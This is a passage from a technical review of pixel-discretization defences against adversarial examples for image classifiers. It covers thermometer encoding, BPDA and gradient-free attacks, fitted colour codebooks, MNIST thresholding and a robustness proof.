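This simple version was enough to defeat several defenses that process the image before classifying it. Guo and colleagues had proposed several such defenses for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, including bit-depth reduction, which is quantization. They reported over 60% accuracy for the strongest combinations. Using identity stand-ins, Athalye and colleagues reduced the strongest defense's accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered. Belousov and colleagues later used the identity version, also called the straight-through estimator, in their tests of dithering.

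A thermometer code needs a different stand-in because it turns one number into many bits. For bit k of a code with l levels, the attack uses a ramp:

rₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

The ramp is 0 while the pixel is darker than the threshold k/l. Above the threshold, it rises with slope 1. For a pixel of 0.66 and ten levels, the values are:

| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
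| True code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of ramp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper relates the ramp to the true code by a floor function, which rounds down. This must be a mistake, because every ramp value in the table is below 1 and rounding down would turn the whole code into zeros. Rounding up gives the correct code, because any positive value becomes 1 and zero stays zero. The mistake doesn't affect the attack as described, which uses the real encoder for the bits and the ramp only for the slopes.

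If g₁ to g₁₀ are the gradients of the loss with respect to the ten bits, the estimated gradient for the pixel is

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ + g₅ + g₆.

Only the bits that are already 1 contribute to the sum. PGD brightens the pixel if the sum is positive and darkens it if the sum is negative. The attack then encodes the altered image with the true thermometer code and repeats the calculation.

This estimate is crude. With 16 levels, for example, a pixel of 0.66 has ten bits set to 1, and the attacker can change only the eleventh, whose threshold is 0.6875, within the budget. But the ramp for that bit is flat at 0.66, so its gradient is missing from the sum. The attack picks the direction to move the pixel by adding up the gradients for ten bits that will not change. The eleventh bit contributes only if the pixel happens to cross 0.6875 during the attack.

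An approximate gradient still works because an attack on thousands of pixel values doesn't need to be right about each one. In the linear classifier with equal weights from the first section, if the attacker moves 60% of the 3,072 values in the harmful direction and 40% in the wrong one, the harmful moves outnumber the others by about 614. Random noise typically gives an excess of only about 55. A gradient estimate that is right slightly more often than chance is therefore enough for a strong attack, and the attack can correct some of its mistakes on later steps. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. They used between 100 and 10,000 across the defenses they studied.

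### Why the forward pass stays real

Running ordinary PGD with the ramp in place of the thermometer code on both the forward and backward passes is simpler, but Athalye and colleagues found it many times less effective than using the ramp on the backward pass alone. The same kind of replacement did not work at all against another defense.

The table above suggests why. The network trained only on codes made of zeros and ones. If it received the ramp instead, a pixel of 0.66 would arrive as 0.56, 0.46, 0.36 and so on, and the ten entries would add up to 1.86 instead of the true code's 6. Neither the loss nor the gradient at such an unfamiliar input is a good guide to the network's loss on real codes.

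Rounding creates a second problem for an attack that replaces the defense with the identity on the forward pass. Such an attack could move a pixel from 0.13 to 0.16 and record a change of 0.03 in the network's input, although the real defense would round both values to 0.15. Thousands of such changes could look like a successful attack but disappear when the attacker submits the image. An attack that uses the real defense on the forward pass computes the actual loss for each image and approximates only the direction of each step.

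### Accuracy under BPDA

Athalye and colleagues first tested a thermometer model without adversarial training and found that the encoding alone gave no robustness to BPDA. The attack reduced accuracy to 1% at ε = 0.015, half the usual budget, and to 0% at ε = 0.031. LS-PGA, a weaker attack, had left the corresponding model in the paper that introduced the encoding with 50.50% accuracy.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* first repeated the inventors' test on the adversarially trained version and got the same result, about 80% accuracy under LS-PGA. According to the paper's conference slides, the researchers reproduced each defense's original claims in this way and showed their findings to its inventors. Reproducing the original result rules out the possibility that they had trained a worse model.

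BPDA then reduced the same model's accuracy to between 20% and 30%. Accounts of the exact figure differ, but other researchers later ran the attack on the released model and measured about 21%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47 to 50% accuracy at the same perturbation limit, so thermometer encoding had made the adversarially trained network substantially less robust.

According to the paper, adding the encoding to adversarial training can do harm because the model trained against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, and never against a strong one. When a network without the encoding is trained with PGD, it trains on images near the worst the attacker can produce, and its weights have to change until it classifies them correctly. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the network became less robust than it would have been without the encoding.

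This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out another cause. Discretization also enlarges the change to any pixel that crosses a boundary, which might make a coded network harder to make robust, whatever attack it trains on. Training a thermometer model against BPDA and comparing it with a plain network trained against PGD would test this, but Athalye and colleagues did not report that experiment. Hashemi and colleagues attacked the existing model, and two later papers described new thermometer models, but these were again trained with LS-PGA. The evidence therefore counts against the defense as its inventors built it, but is less conclusive about whether a well-trained thermometer network could at least match a plain one.

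### An attack that needs no gradient

BPDA also gives an upper bound, and for this model the bound was loose. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacked the same released models without using their weights or gradients. For each image, the method keeps a probability distribution over altered images within the budget. It draws 300 of them, measures how close each comes to fooling the model, and shifts the centre of the distribution towards the more effective ones. It repeats this up to 600 times, for a total of up to 180,000 queries per image.

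Averaging the loss over random draws of the input smooths out the steps that discretization creates. If a pixel value varies at random around 0.66, each draw either exceeds 0.6875 or doesn't, so the eleventh bit is always 0 or 1. But the share of draws in which it is 1 rises smoothly as the centre of the distribution rises, and the average loss changes smoothly with it. The attack uses the slope of this average loss, since the model itself has no slope to follow.

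They reported how often each attack succeeded on images that the model had classified correctly. Multiplying the clean accuracy by the share of failed attacks turns this into robust accuracy at ε = 0.031:

| Attack | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 88.5% | 87.3% |
| ZOO | 88.5% | 73% |
| QL | 51% | 52% |
| BPDA | 21% | 46% |
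| NATTACK | 8% | 45% |

The two models are almost equal on clean images. On the plain model, which has ordinary gradients, the two strongest attacks agree to within a point, a good sign that the estimate is close to the truth, though the plain model's figures come from only 1,000 images. On the thermometer model, the gradient-free attack succeeded on more than half of the images that had survived BPDA. The missing boundary bits in the ramp may be part of the reason. The encoded network scores about 37 points lower than the plain one here, whereas in the inventors' own tests it scored about 37 points higher (79.16% against 41.78%).

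ZOO also works without access to the weights, but it estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs for slightly different images. If the differences are too small to push a pixel across a boundary, the outputs are identical and the estimated gradient is zero, as is the true gradient. ZOO fooled an ordinary network of this kind on 99.3% of images but did not fool either thermometer model on any image. A defender who relied on ZOO as an independent check would therefore have overestimated the encoding's robustness.

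The QL attack estimates a gradient from random samples and then takes PGD steps. Under this attack, the thermometer model looks as robust as the plain one. Li and colleagues changed QL into their own attack one piece at a time, keeping the thermometer model and the budget fixed, and recorded the success rate after each change. Including the budget limit in the function being sampled, so that every sample is an image the attacker could submit, raised the rate from 42.3% to 54.7%. Searching over a transformed version of the pixel values raised it to 83.3%, and rescaling the measured losses in each round raised it to 90.9%.

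The same paper shows that a model can resist transfer attacks and still be vulnerable to direct ones. Adversarial examples built on an ordinary network with the same architecture transferred comparatively well to the thermometer model without adversarial training. They had very little success on the adversarially trained one, whose accuracy under direct attack is about 8%. The absence of a reversal in the inventors' CIFAR-100 results is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

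### What was wrong with LS-PGA

Surveys usually attribute the failure of thermometer encoding to hidden gradients. Wiyatno and colleagues classify the defense as gradient masking that BPDA can circumvent. *DeepRobust* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the manual for a software library of attacks and defenses, also classifies it as gradient masking. Hidden gradients fully explain why ordinary PGD fails against the encoding, but not why LS-PGA does. LS-PGA searches over softened bucket choices and never differentiates the step function, so it has a usable gradient from the loss to its logits.

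The printed settings suggest a simple answer, which is that the search hardly moved. LS-PGA gives each reachable bucket a starting logit drawn from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then takes seven steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10 with 16 levels, nearly every pixel has two reachable buckets, and the one with the higher logit at the end wins. Each step can raise one logit by 0.01 and lower the other by 0.01, so seven steps can change the gap between them by at most

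7 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.14.

The starting gap is usually far larger. The difference between two independent standard normal values has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, and lies between −0.14 and 0.14 about 8% of the time. For the other 92% of pixels, the initial random draw determines the outcome.

The pixel with value 0.66 from the previous section is typical. Its logits were 0.4 for bucket 11 and −0.2 for bucket 12, a gap of 0.6. If the gradient favours bucket 12 at every step, the gap shrinks to 0.46 after seven steps. Bucket 11 still has the higher logit, so the attack returns the pixel's original code. Changing the code would take more than 30 steps.

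About half of the pixels start in the more harmful bucket by chance. This includes half of the 8% within reach, so the attack can improve only the remaining 4% of pixels. Even with a perfect gradient, about 54% of the pixels end up in the harmful bucket, compared with 50% for a random choice. If the effects of the pixels add up, as in a linear model, the attack covers about 8% of the distance from random noise to the worst case.

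This would also explain the damage to adversarial training. Training on such images is largely training on random noise within the budget, and a network learns to resist noise much more easily than a deliberately aligned change.

The temperature setting makes this problem worse. The original paper describes a temperature that decays, so that the blended codes become more like true codes as the search goes on. But the printed factor is 1.2, and multiplying by it at each step raises the temperature, from T = 1 to about 3.6 after seven steps. For the pixel above, the eleventh bit would then be 0.47, far from the 0 or 1 of a true code, just before the attack replaces it with a 0.

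A larger step would have removed the first problem. Seven steps of 0.2 can change the gap by 2.8, enough to overturn about 95% of the starting draws. The same change takes 140 steps of 0.01.

These calculations use the published settings, which may differ from those used in the experiments. The inventors also reported that the attack's step size made little difference on MNIST. If LS-PGA had been failing because it moved too little, larger steps should have helped. But MNIST is a poor test of this, because after adversarial training even the inventors' plain networks were about as robust there as the encoded ones, and a robust network will score well against both weak and strong attacks. The same test on CIFAR-10 would have been much more informative.

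### Later papers that kept the old attack

LS-PGA remained in use after 2018, with inconsistent results. *Pixel to Binary Embedding Towards Robustness for CNNs* (2022) proposed a new binary code for pixel values and compared it with one-hot and thermometer codes on CIFAR-10. It ran LS-PGA with the inventors' settings of seven steps and a factor of 1.2. After adversarial training, the thermometer model had 48.4% accuracy under attack and the one-hot model had 47.9%.

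The inventors had reported 79.16% for thermometer codes and 67.83% for one-hot codes. Differences in the networks and their training may account for some of the drop, but 31 points is a large drop for an attack with the same name, number of steps and temperature factor. The advantage of thermometer over one-hot codes also shrank, from 11 points to half a point. That advantage was always hard to explain and now looks like a product of the particular training and attack.

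The proposed code did better than either, with 54.7% accuracy, when its training included a consistency term. With the weight of that term set to zero, accuracy was still 40.7%. This resembles the original thermometer model's 50.50% accuracy under LS-PGA without adversarial training. BPDA reduced the accuracy of a model of that kind to zero.

Another group set out to improve the defense itself. Li, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training*, added a triplet loss to the training of several existing defenses. The extra term rewards a network for representing an adversarial example much as it represents the original image, and differently from an image of another class. They acknowledged that attackers had already broken thermometer encoding and other defenses based on obfuscated gradients, and then tested their thermometer models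 with the fast gradient sign method and LS-PGA:

| Model after seven iterations | Error on clean images | Error under single-step attack | Error under LS-PGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 10.1% | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| Thermometer encoding with triplet loss | 7.2% | 15.1% | 13.4% |

An error of 13.4% means a robust accuracy of 86.6%, roughly 12 points above the best since measured on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at about the same budget. In the same table, the single-step attack caused more errors on the improved model than LS-PGA did. This is the first of the other four signs of hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues had listed a year earlier.

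## Codebooks fitted to the data, compared across five image datasets

The defenses described so far used evenly spaced levels that did not depend on the images, except for the thresholds that Menet and colleagues trained. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked whether codewords chosen from the data would do better.

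They motivated the idea with single-pixel images in which the pixel is close to 0.6 in one class and close to 1 in the other. With the codewords 0 and 1, both classes round to 1, and no classifier can tell them apart. The codewords 0.6 and 1 would keep the classes separate. The boundary between these codewords is 0.8, so an attacker who can change the pixel by at most 0.1 could not move an image from either class across it.

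The defense replaces each pixel with the nearest codeword and gives the result to an ordinary network. The network still receives colours rather than one-hot or thermometer bits, so its first layer gains no extra flexibility. These experiments therefore test only whether rounding removes small perturbations.

### Choosing the codewords

The codewords in a codebook must be far enough apart that a small perturbation does not change which one is nearest to a pixel, a property Chen and colleagues call separability. The codewords must also preserve enough of the image for a classifier to work with. Adding codewords preserves more detail but puts them closer together, which makes it easier to push a pixel from one to the next.

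In a colour image, each codeword is a complete colour with its own red, green and blue values. Rounding each channel to eight levels allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 colours in a regular grid, whereas a fitted codebook can put its colours wherever the training images have many pixels. Chen and colleagues wrote an algorithm that does this:

1. Count how often each colour occurs among all the pixels of the training images.
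2. Add the most frequent colour to the codebook.
3. Delete all pixels within a distance r of that colour, where distance means the largest difference in any channel.
4. Repeat with the remaining pixels until the codebook has k codewords.

As a made-up example, suppose grey values run from 0 to 255 and r = 16. In the training images, 0 appears 900 times, 5 appears 400 times, 70 appears 350 times, 60 appears 300 times and 200 appears 250 times. The algorithm first picks 0 and deletes the pixels at 0 and 5. It then picks 70, which also removes 60, and finally 200. The value 5 was the second most frequent, but it is too close to 0 to get its own codeword.

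The deletion step keeps any two codewords more than r levels apart. With r = 16, a pixel that exactly matches a codeword still maps to it after an attack with a budget of 8/255, because the pixel moves at most 8 levels and stays at least 9 from any other codeword. A pixel about halfway between two codewords lacks this protection, and the algorithm cannot control how many such pixels the images contain.

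Chen and colleagues also tried k-medoids, a standard clustering method. It starts with k randomly chosen pixels as codewords and adds up the distance from each pixel to its nearest codeword. It then repeatedly tries swapping a codeword for another pixel, keeping the swap if the total falls. This keeps the average rounding error small but does not enforce a minimum distance between codewords. The better-known k-means method gave worse results, which the researchers attributed to its sensitivity to outliers.

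### Attacking a codebook

The attacker knows both the network and the codebook. To attack discretized models, Chen and colleagues used BPDA. Their smooth stand-in for the backward pass is a weighted average of all the codewords:

g(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ·exp(−α|x − cⱼ|) / Σⱼ exp(−α|x − cⱼ|)

Here x is the pixel and c₁ to cₖ are the codewords. The weights are a softmax of the negative distances, so nearby codewords count for more. As α grows, the weights fall more sharply with distance and g approaches the real rounding.

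On MNIST, with the codewords 0 and 1 and α = 10, the stand-in g maps a pixel of 0.40 to about 0.12 and a pixel of 0.45 to about 0.27, while the real rounding maps both to 0. The slope of g therefore reflects that brightening the pixel brings it closer to the white codeword. But g rises everywhere between 0 and 1, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so with two codewords PGD moves each pixel in the same direction as it would if the identity function replaced g.

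For colour codebooks the two can differ, because a change in red may bring a pixel closer to a codeword that also has different green and blue values. Chen and colleagues used α = 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 255. At that setting, a codeword 10 levels farther from the pixel than the nearest one still gets 37% as much weight, so the stand-in is a blend of many colours.

### Evenly spaced levels on the five datasets

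The baseline was quantization of each channel, which Xu and colleagues had proposed as color-depth reduction, part of a defense called feature squeezing. Chen and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. Fashion-MNIST has greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark has photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. Chen and colleagues removed its very dark images because these are easier to attack. For ImageNet, they used a subset from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks.

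For each dataset, they tested a standard network, trained on clean images only, and an adversarially trained one. The table shows accuracy before and after adding the rounding step, without retraining the network:

| Dataset and network | Levels per channel | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 2 | 100 | 99.2% → 98.8% | 0.0% → 75.4% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 2 | 100 | 98.4% → 98.2% | 92.7% → 97.3% |
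| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 2 | 100 | 91.2% → 77.2% | 0.0% → 38.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarially trained | 2 | 100 | 86.3% → 82.7% | 71.5% → 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8 | 40 | 95.0% → 83.7% | 4.2% → 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8 | 40 | 87.3% → 86.5% | 45.5% → 46.8% |
| Traffic signs, standard | 8 | 40 | 97.4% → 95.1% | 7.8% → 18.3% |
| Traffic signs, adversarially trained | 8 | 40 | 94.1% → 93.1% | 74.3% → 74.5% |
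| ImageNet, standard | 8 | 1 | 94.5% → 88.1% | 27.5% → 30.8% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 10 | 40 | 96.4% → 94.8% | 4.9% → 12.3% |

The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 2/255 for the standard network and 8/255 for the adversarially trained one, and on ImageNet it was 4/255 for the adversarially trained network. Because the attacks differ between rows, robust accuracy can be compared only within a row.

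Only MNIST shows a large gain in robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Fashion-MNIST has the same image size and number of classes, but two levels are too few for it. Rounding lowered the standard network's clean accuracy by 14 points and made the adversarially trained network less robust. A threshold at mid-grey destroys much of the shading and texture in images of clothes.

On the colour datasets other than ImageNet, rounding barely changed the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the 40-step attack from 4.9% to 12.3%. The ImageNet network was weak before rounding because its adversarial training had used single-step attacks.

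The result for the standard ImageNet network is very weak evidence for the defense, because the attack took only one step. That step left even the undefended network with 27.5% accuracy, whereas multi-step attacks typically reduce such networks to about zero. A single step tests the rounded network especially poorly because BPDA's gradients are only approximate, so the gain of 3.3 points may be due to the weak attack.

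### Fitted codebooks on colour photographs

Chen and colleagues studied the size of the codebook most closely on CIFAR-10. In this table, each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy. All attacks took 40 steps, with a budget of 2/255 for the standard networks and 8/255 for the adversarially trained one:

| Codewords | Standard network | Standard network, retrained on rounded images | Adversarially trained network |
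|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.2% / 15.9% | 68.5% / 46.7% | 63.2% / 24.4% |
| 10 | 42.7% / 16.4% | 81.6% / 43.4% | 78.3% / 34.7% |
| 50 | 67.7% / 12.5% | 89.7% / 37.1% | 84.3% / 39.5% |
| 100 | 86.3% / 7.6% | 92.8% / 23.9% | 86.0% / 42.5% |
| 300 | 91.3% / 7.6% | 94.4% / 20.5% | 87.3% / 46.9% |
| No rounding | 96.2% / 3.0% | – | 87.3% / 45.6% |

With 300 codewords, the standard network had only 7.6% accuracy at a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. The adversarially trained network gained 1.3 points.

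Very small codebooks look much better if the network is retrained, but two colours are still a poor substitute for adversarial training. A standard network trained on two-colour images had 46.7% robust accuracy at an attack budget of 2/255, but it misclassified almost a third of the clean images. The adversarially trained network without a codebook had about the same robust accuracy at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was 19 points higher.

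The retrained network with 300 codewords had clean accuracy within two points of the original network's, and its robust accuracy rose from 3.0% to 20.5%. This is a real improvement if the attack was close to the best possible. However, BPDA was the only attack used on the discretized networks, and it had missed many adversarial examples for thermometer encoding that a gradient-free attack later found.

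Smaller codebooks helped the standard networks but harmed the adversarially trained one. Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training moves images farther from the network's decision boundaries, so a finer codebook preserves more detail without making attacks easier. The jumps that rounding creates may also contribute. For the smallest codebooks, r was 64, so a pixel that changes codeword jumps by at least 65 levels in some channel, whereas the network had trained on changes of at most 8 levels.

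To see whether fitting the codewords to the data helped at all, one can pair fitted codebooks with evenly spaced ones that give similar clean accuracy. These are standard CIFAR-10 networks, retrained on rounded images and attacked for 40 steps at 2/255:

| Evenly spaced colours | Clean / robust accuracy | Fitted codewords | Clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80.4% / 46.4% | 10 | 81.6% / 43.4% |
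| 512 | 92.3% / 28.1% | 100 | 92.8% / 23.9% |
| 4,096 | 94.2% / 13.8% | 300 | 94.4% / 20.5% |

Fitting the codebook reduced the number of colours needed for a given clean accuracy, from 4,096 to 300 in the last row. It did not consistently improve robustness, since evenly spaced colours did better in two of the three pairs. For the adversarially trained network at 8/255, robust accuracy was 46.9% with 300 fitted codewords and 47.2% with evenly spaced rounding to 32 levels per channel, and clean accuracy was almost equal.

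The choice of fitting method also mattered little. With 300 codewords from k-medoids, the standard network had 92.9% clean accuracy and 7.4% robust accuracy at 2/255, and the adversarially trained network had 86.5% clean accuracy and 47.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. A flaw in the density-based algorithm is therefore a less likely explanation for the disappointing results.

The pattern was the same on the other colour datasets. A codebook of 50 colours made the standard traffic-sign network more robust to a 40-step attack but did little for the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, a codebook of 300 colours made both networks slightly more robust to a 10-step attack.

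Rounding also didn't solve a larger problem on CIFAR-10, which is that a network can be robust on the training images but much less robust on the test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had trained a network that classified almost all the training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it generalized well except under attack. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they used their codebook.

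### From "effective" to "unlikely to work"

In May 2018, Chen and colleagues called the method effective at improving robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, published at a security conference in 2019, they concluded that it would probably fail except on very simple images.

In the later measurements, robust accuracy still rises on all three datasets, which is consistent with the first claim if "effective" means any improvement. On CIFAR-10, however, it rises only from 3.0% to 7.6% for a standard network and from 45.6% to 46.9% for an adversarially trained one. The standard network still fails on 92% of attacked images, which makes it too unreliable to use, and the adversarially trained network gains no more than it would from plain rounding.

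The later paper also compares fitted codebooks with evenly spaced levels, and it includes Fashion-MNIST and traffic signs, where adversarially trained networks gained little or nothing from discretization. It concludes that discretization alone is unlikely to make a non-robust network robust, except on very simple data.

The Fashion-MNIST results changed between drafts. One draft gives the standard network a clean accuracy of 99.20%, nearly identical to the 99.17% for handwritten digits, and a robust accuracy of 79.96% after rounding to two levels. The table covering all five datasets gives 91.18% and 38.07% instead. The lower figures are more believable, because ordinary networks usually classify somewhat over 90% of Fashion-MNIST images correctly. They leave MNIST as the only one of the five datasets where the defense clearly works, whereas the higher figures had made clothing look about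 as easy to defend as digits, at least for a standard network.

### Black-and-white digits

On MNIST, fitting a codebook makes no difference. Both algorithms choose codewords at or near 0 and 1, so they turn pixels black or white with a boundary at about 0.5, just as rounding to two levels does. With k-medoids, for example, the standard network had 75.5% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 under a 100-step attack, and the adversarially trained one had 97.2%.

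With a budget of 0.3, an attacker cannot push a fully black or white pixel across the threshold, but can push any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8. Real digits have such grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, and each one that crosses changes the network's input from black to white or the reverse. The attack therefore still fooled the standard network on almost a quarter of the images.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues tested black-and-white digits with a much wider range of attacks. Some attacks computed gradients by treating the threshold as the identity function, some estimated gradients from the model's outputs, and others used only the model's final decisions or transferred adversarial examples from another network. They counted the model as fooled on an image if any attack succeeded.

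They also built a classifier called ABS, for "analysis by synthesis". It learns a separate generative model for each digit from 0 to 9 and assigns an image to the digit whose model can best reproduce it. Adding a threshold at 0.5 to this classifier and to an ordinary convolutional network gave these results:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Change of ℓ2 length up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
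|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with threshold | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with threshold | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Thresholding helped two very different classifiers against many attack methods under the per-pixel budget. It raised accuracy by 64 points for the ordinary network and 69 for ABS, though the thresholded ABS also had a small adjustment to the weight of each class.

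However, thresholding made both classifiers less robust to changes of limited ℓ2 length. Without a threshold, turning nine black pixels white is a change of length √9 = 3. With a threshold, the attacker only has to raise each pixel to 0.5, and the network still receives nine white pixels. The length of that change is √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, just within the limit. Grey pixels need even smaller changes. The ℓ∞ budget is the most favourable measure for this defense because it limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel by less doesn't let the attacker change others by more.

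Schott and colleagues argued that adversarial training on MNIST is not much better than simple thresholding. Accuracy falls to one half at a budget of ε = 0.34 for both networks. The adversarially trained network is more accurate at ε = 0.3, with 88% against 64%, but it was trained on attacks of exactly that size, and its accuracy drops steeply just beyond it.

### How robust is the best digit classifier?

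These results also suggest that Chen and colleagues' MNIST figures are somewhat too high. Their standard network, retrained on black-and-white digits, had 80.9% robust accuracy, compared with 64% for a similar thresholded network from Schott and colleagues. Differences between the networks may explain part of the gap. But Schott and colleagues' network had 70% accuracy against a repeated gradient attack close to the one Chen and colleagues used, and combining that attack with the others lowered the figure to 64%.

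The most impressive figure, 97.3% for the adversarially trained network, is harder to judge because that network had trained on ordinary grey digits and received black-and-white ones only in the test. When Chen and colleagues adversarially retrained the network with the rounding in place, its robust accuracy fell to 92.9%. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports 91.14% at ε = 0.3 for a similar model, adversarially trained with a threshold at its input. That is only 1.4 points higher than the 89.72% for the adversarially trained network without a threshold.

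The higher figure could be genuine, since the threshold removes the perturbation from all but the grey pixels, and an adversarially trained network may still classify well when a few of those cross the threshold. But the attack may also have missed some harmful changes. Schmidt and colleagues point out that adversarial training on MNIST tends to produce first-layer units that act as thresholds, with a response such as max(x − 0.3, 0). Such a unit has zero gradient at x = 0.

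BPDA computes the gradient at the rounded image, in which every dark pixel is exactly 0. A grey pixel of 0.4 would be a good target, since the attacker can raise it past 0.5 and turn it white. But if the network reads the pixel only through units of this kind, the gradient doesn't show that changing it would help, and the attack may leave it unchanged unless a random start has already pushed it past 0.5. Retraining with rounded inputs removes the need for such units, which would fit the lower score. This explanation is speculative, but an attack that needs no gradient could test it.

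### Thresholds without rounding

Schmidt and colleagues built similar threshold units into an MNIST network by hand, replacing its first layer with two fixed channels, max(x − ε, 0) and max(x − (1 − ε), 0). If an attacker raises a black pixel by up to ε, the first channel still outputs zero, and so does the second when ε is below one half. This completely removes perturbations of black pixels, though white pixels can still vary. Since most of a digit image is black background, this removes most of what the attacker can do.

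Against a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, the fixed layer brought an MNIST network close to the best robust accuracy then known, without other changes to the architecture or training. With adversarial training, the network also needed far fewer training images to become robust. The original network could have learned the layer's two channels, so fixing them only restricted what it could compute. The network benefited because it did not have to learn the thresholds from data.

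The same kind of layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results, although the layer does no rounding and the experiments used different networks. In both cases, the defense depended on the images being nearly black and white.

Even on MNIST, a threshold can make a model robust to changes that should alter its answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows this with a thresholded model that tolerates changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel. An attacker can fade existing strokes and add new grey ones until people read a different digit, while keeping every pixel on its original side of the threshold. Thresholding the altered image gives the same result as thresholding the original, so the model confidently gives the old label. This counts as a success under the usual definition of robust accuracy,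 which treats the original label as correct for any change within the budget.

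## What can be proved about discretization

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robustness, and the first such bounds for thermometer encoding were far too high. A proof gives a lower bound that covers every change within the budget, including those no attack has tried, and hidden gradients cannot inflate it. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, but discretization helps in one respect because it leaves an attacker only a finite number of discretized images to choose from.

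### Codewords that are far apart

Chen and colleagues proved that a fitted codebook defeats all sufficiently small attacks if pixel values form tight, well-separated clusters. In their idealized model, every pixel starts as one of k true codewords, any two of which are at least Γ apart. A random disturbance then moves each pixel slightly off its codeword. They assumed that:

- each true codeword accounts for an equal share of the pixels, on average (a minimum share would also do);
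- no disturbance is larger than Γ/8;
- a disturbance of size t has probability α·exp(−t²/σ²), so small disturbances are more common than large ones.

The defender does not know the true codewords and has to estimate them from training images. The theorem uses a number ν, which limits how far a fitted codeword can be from the true one:

ν = σ·√ln(1/(1/k − 2γ/α)), with γ = √((4/N)·ln(K/δ))

Here N is the number of training pixels, K the number of levels per channel, δ the accepted chance that the fitting fails, and γ a sampling error that shrinks as N grows. With unlimited data and two codewords, ν is about 0.83σ.

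If Γ > 16ν and the codebook algorithm deletes all pixels within r = 2ν of each codeword it picks, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no attack of size up to 5ν can do more harm than replacing each true codeword with a value at most ν away.

The proof first shows that the algorithm finds codewords close to the true ones. Undisturbed pixels lie exactly on the true codewords, so with enough data, any value more than ν from all of them is rarer than the true codewords. The algorithm's first pick is therefore within ν of a true codeword. Deleting everything within 2ν of the pick removes all values within ν of that true codeword but leaves the other true codewords, which are more than 16ν away. After k rounds, the algorithm has one fitted codeword for each true one.

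Chen and colleagues leave the second half of the proof to the reader, but it needs only the triangle inequality. The disturbance moves a pixel at most Γ/8 from its true codeword, the attack moves it at most another 5ν, and the fitted codeword is off by at most ν. The pixel is thus at most Γ/8 + 6ν from its own fitted codeword and at least 7Γ/8 − 6ν from any other. It rounds correctly if

Γ/8 + 6ν < 7Γ/8 − 6ν,

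which is true exactly when Γ > 16ν.

For example, let the true codewords be 0 and 1 and let ν = 0.05, so that 16ν = 0.8 is less than Γ = 1. The tolerated attack size is 0.25. Suppose the fitted codewords are 0.05 and 0.95. A black pixel with a disturbance of 0.10 ends at 0.35 after the attacker adds 0.25. This is 0.30 from the lower codeword and 0.60 from the upper one, so the pixel still rounds to 0.05.

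The clean pixel would also have rounded to 0.05, so the attack has no effect. But the network still receives 0.05 where the true value was 0, and the theorem doesn't help if the network misclassifies images with errors of this size. The codebook can extend the base model's tolerance to 5ν only if the model already tolerates an error of ν. This is easier than resisting an attack of size ν, because the error is fixed once the codebook is fitted and is the same for every pixel with the same true codeword. A defender can measure the error's effect on clean images or retrain the network on rounded ones.

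The factor of five comes from the choice of constants. The same inequality gives a general limit on the attack size:

ε < 3Γ/8 − ν

The tolerated budget therefore depends mainly on the distance between codewords. For black-and-white images with Γ = 1, the budget is just under 0.375 if every pixel is within 0.125 of pure black or pure white.

The formula for the sampling error has a minor flaw. It treats all N pixels as independent, but pixels from the same image are not. Counting images instead of pixels would fix this but make γ larger.

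### Checking every reachable image

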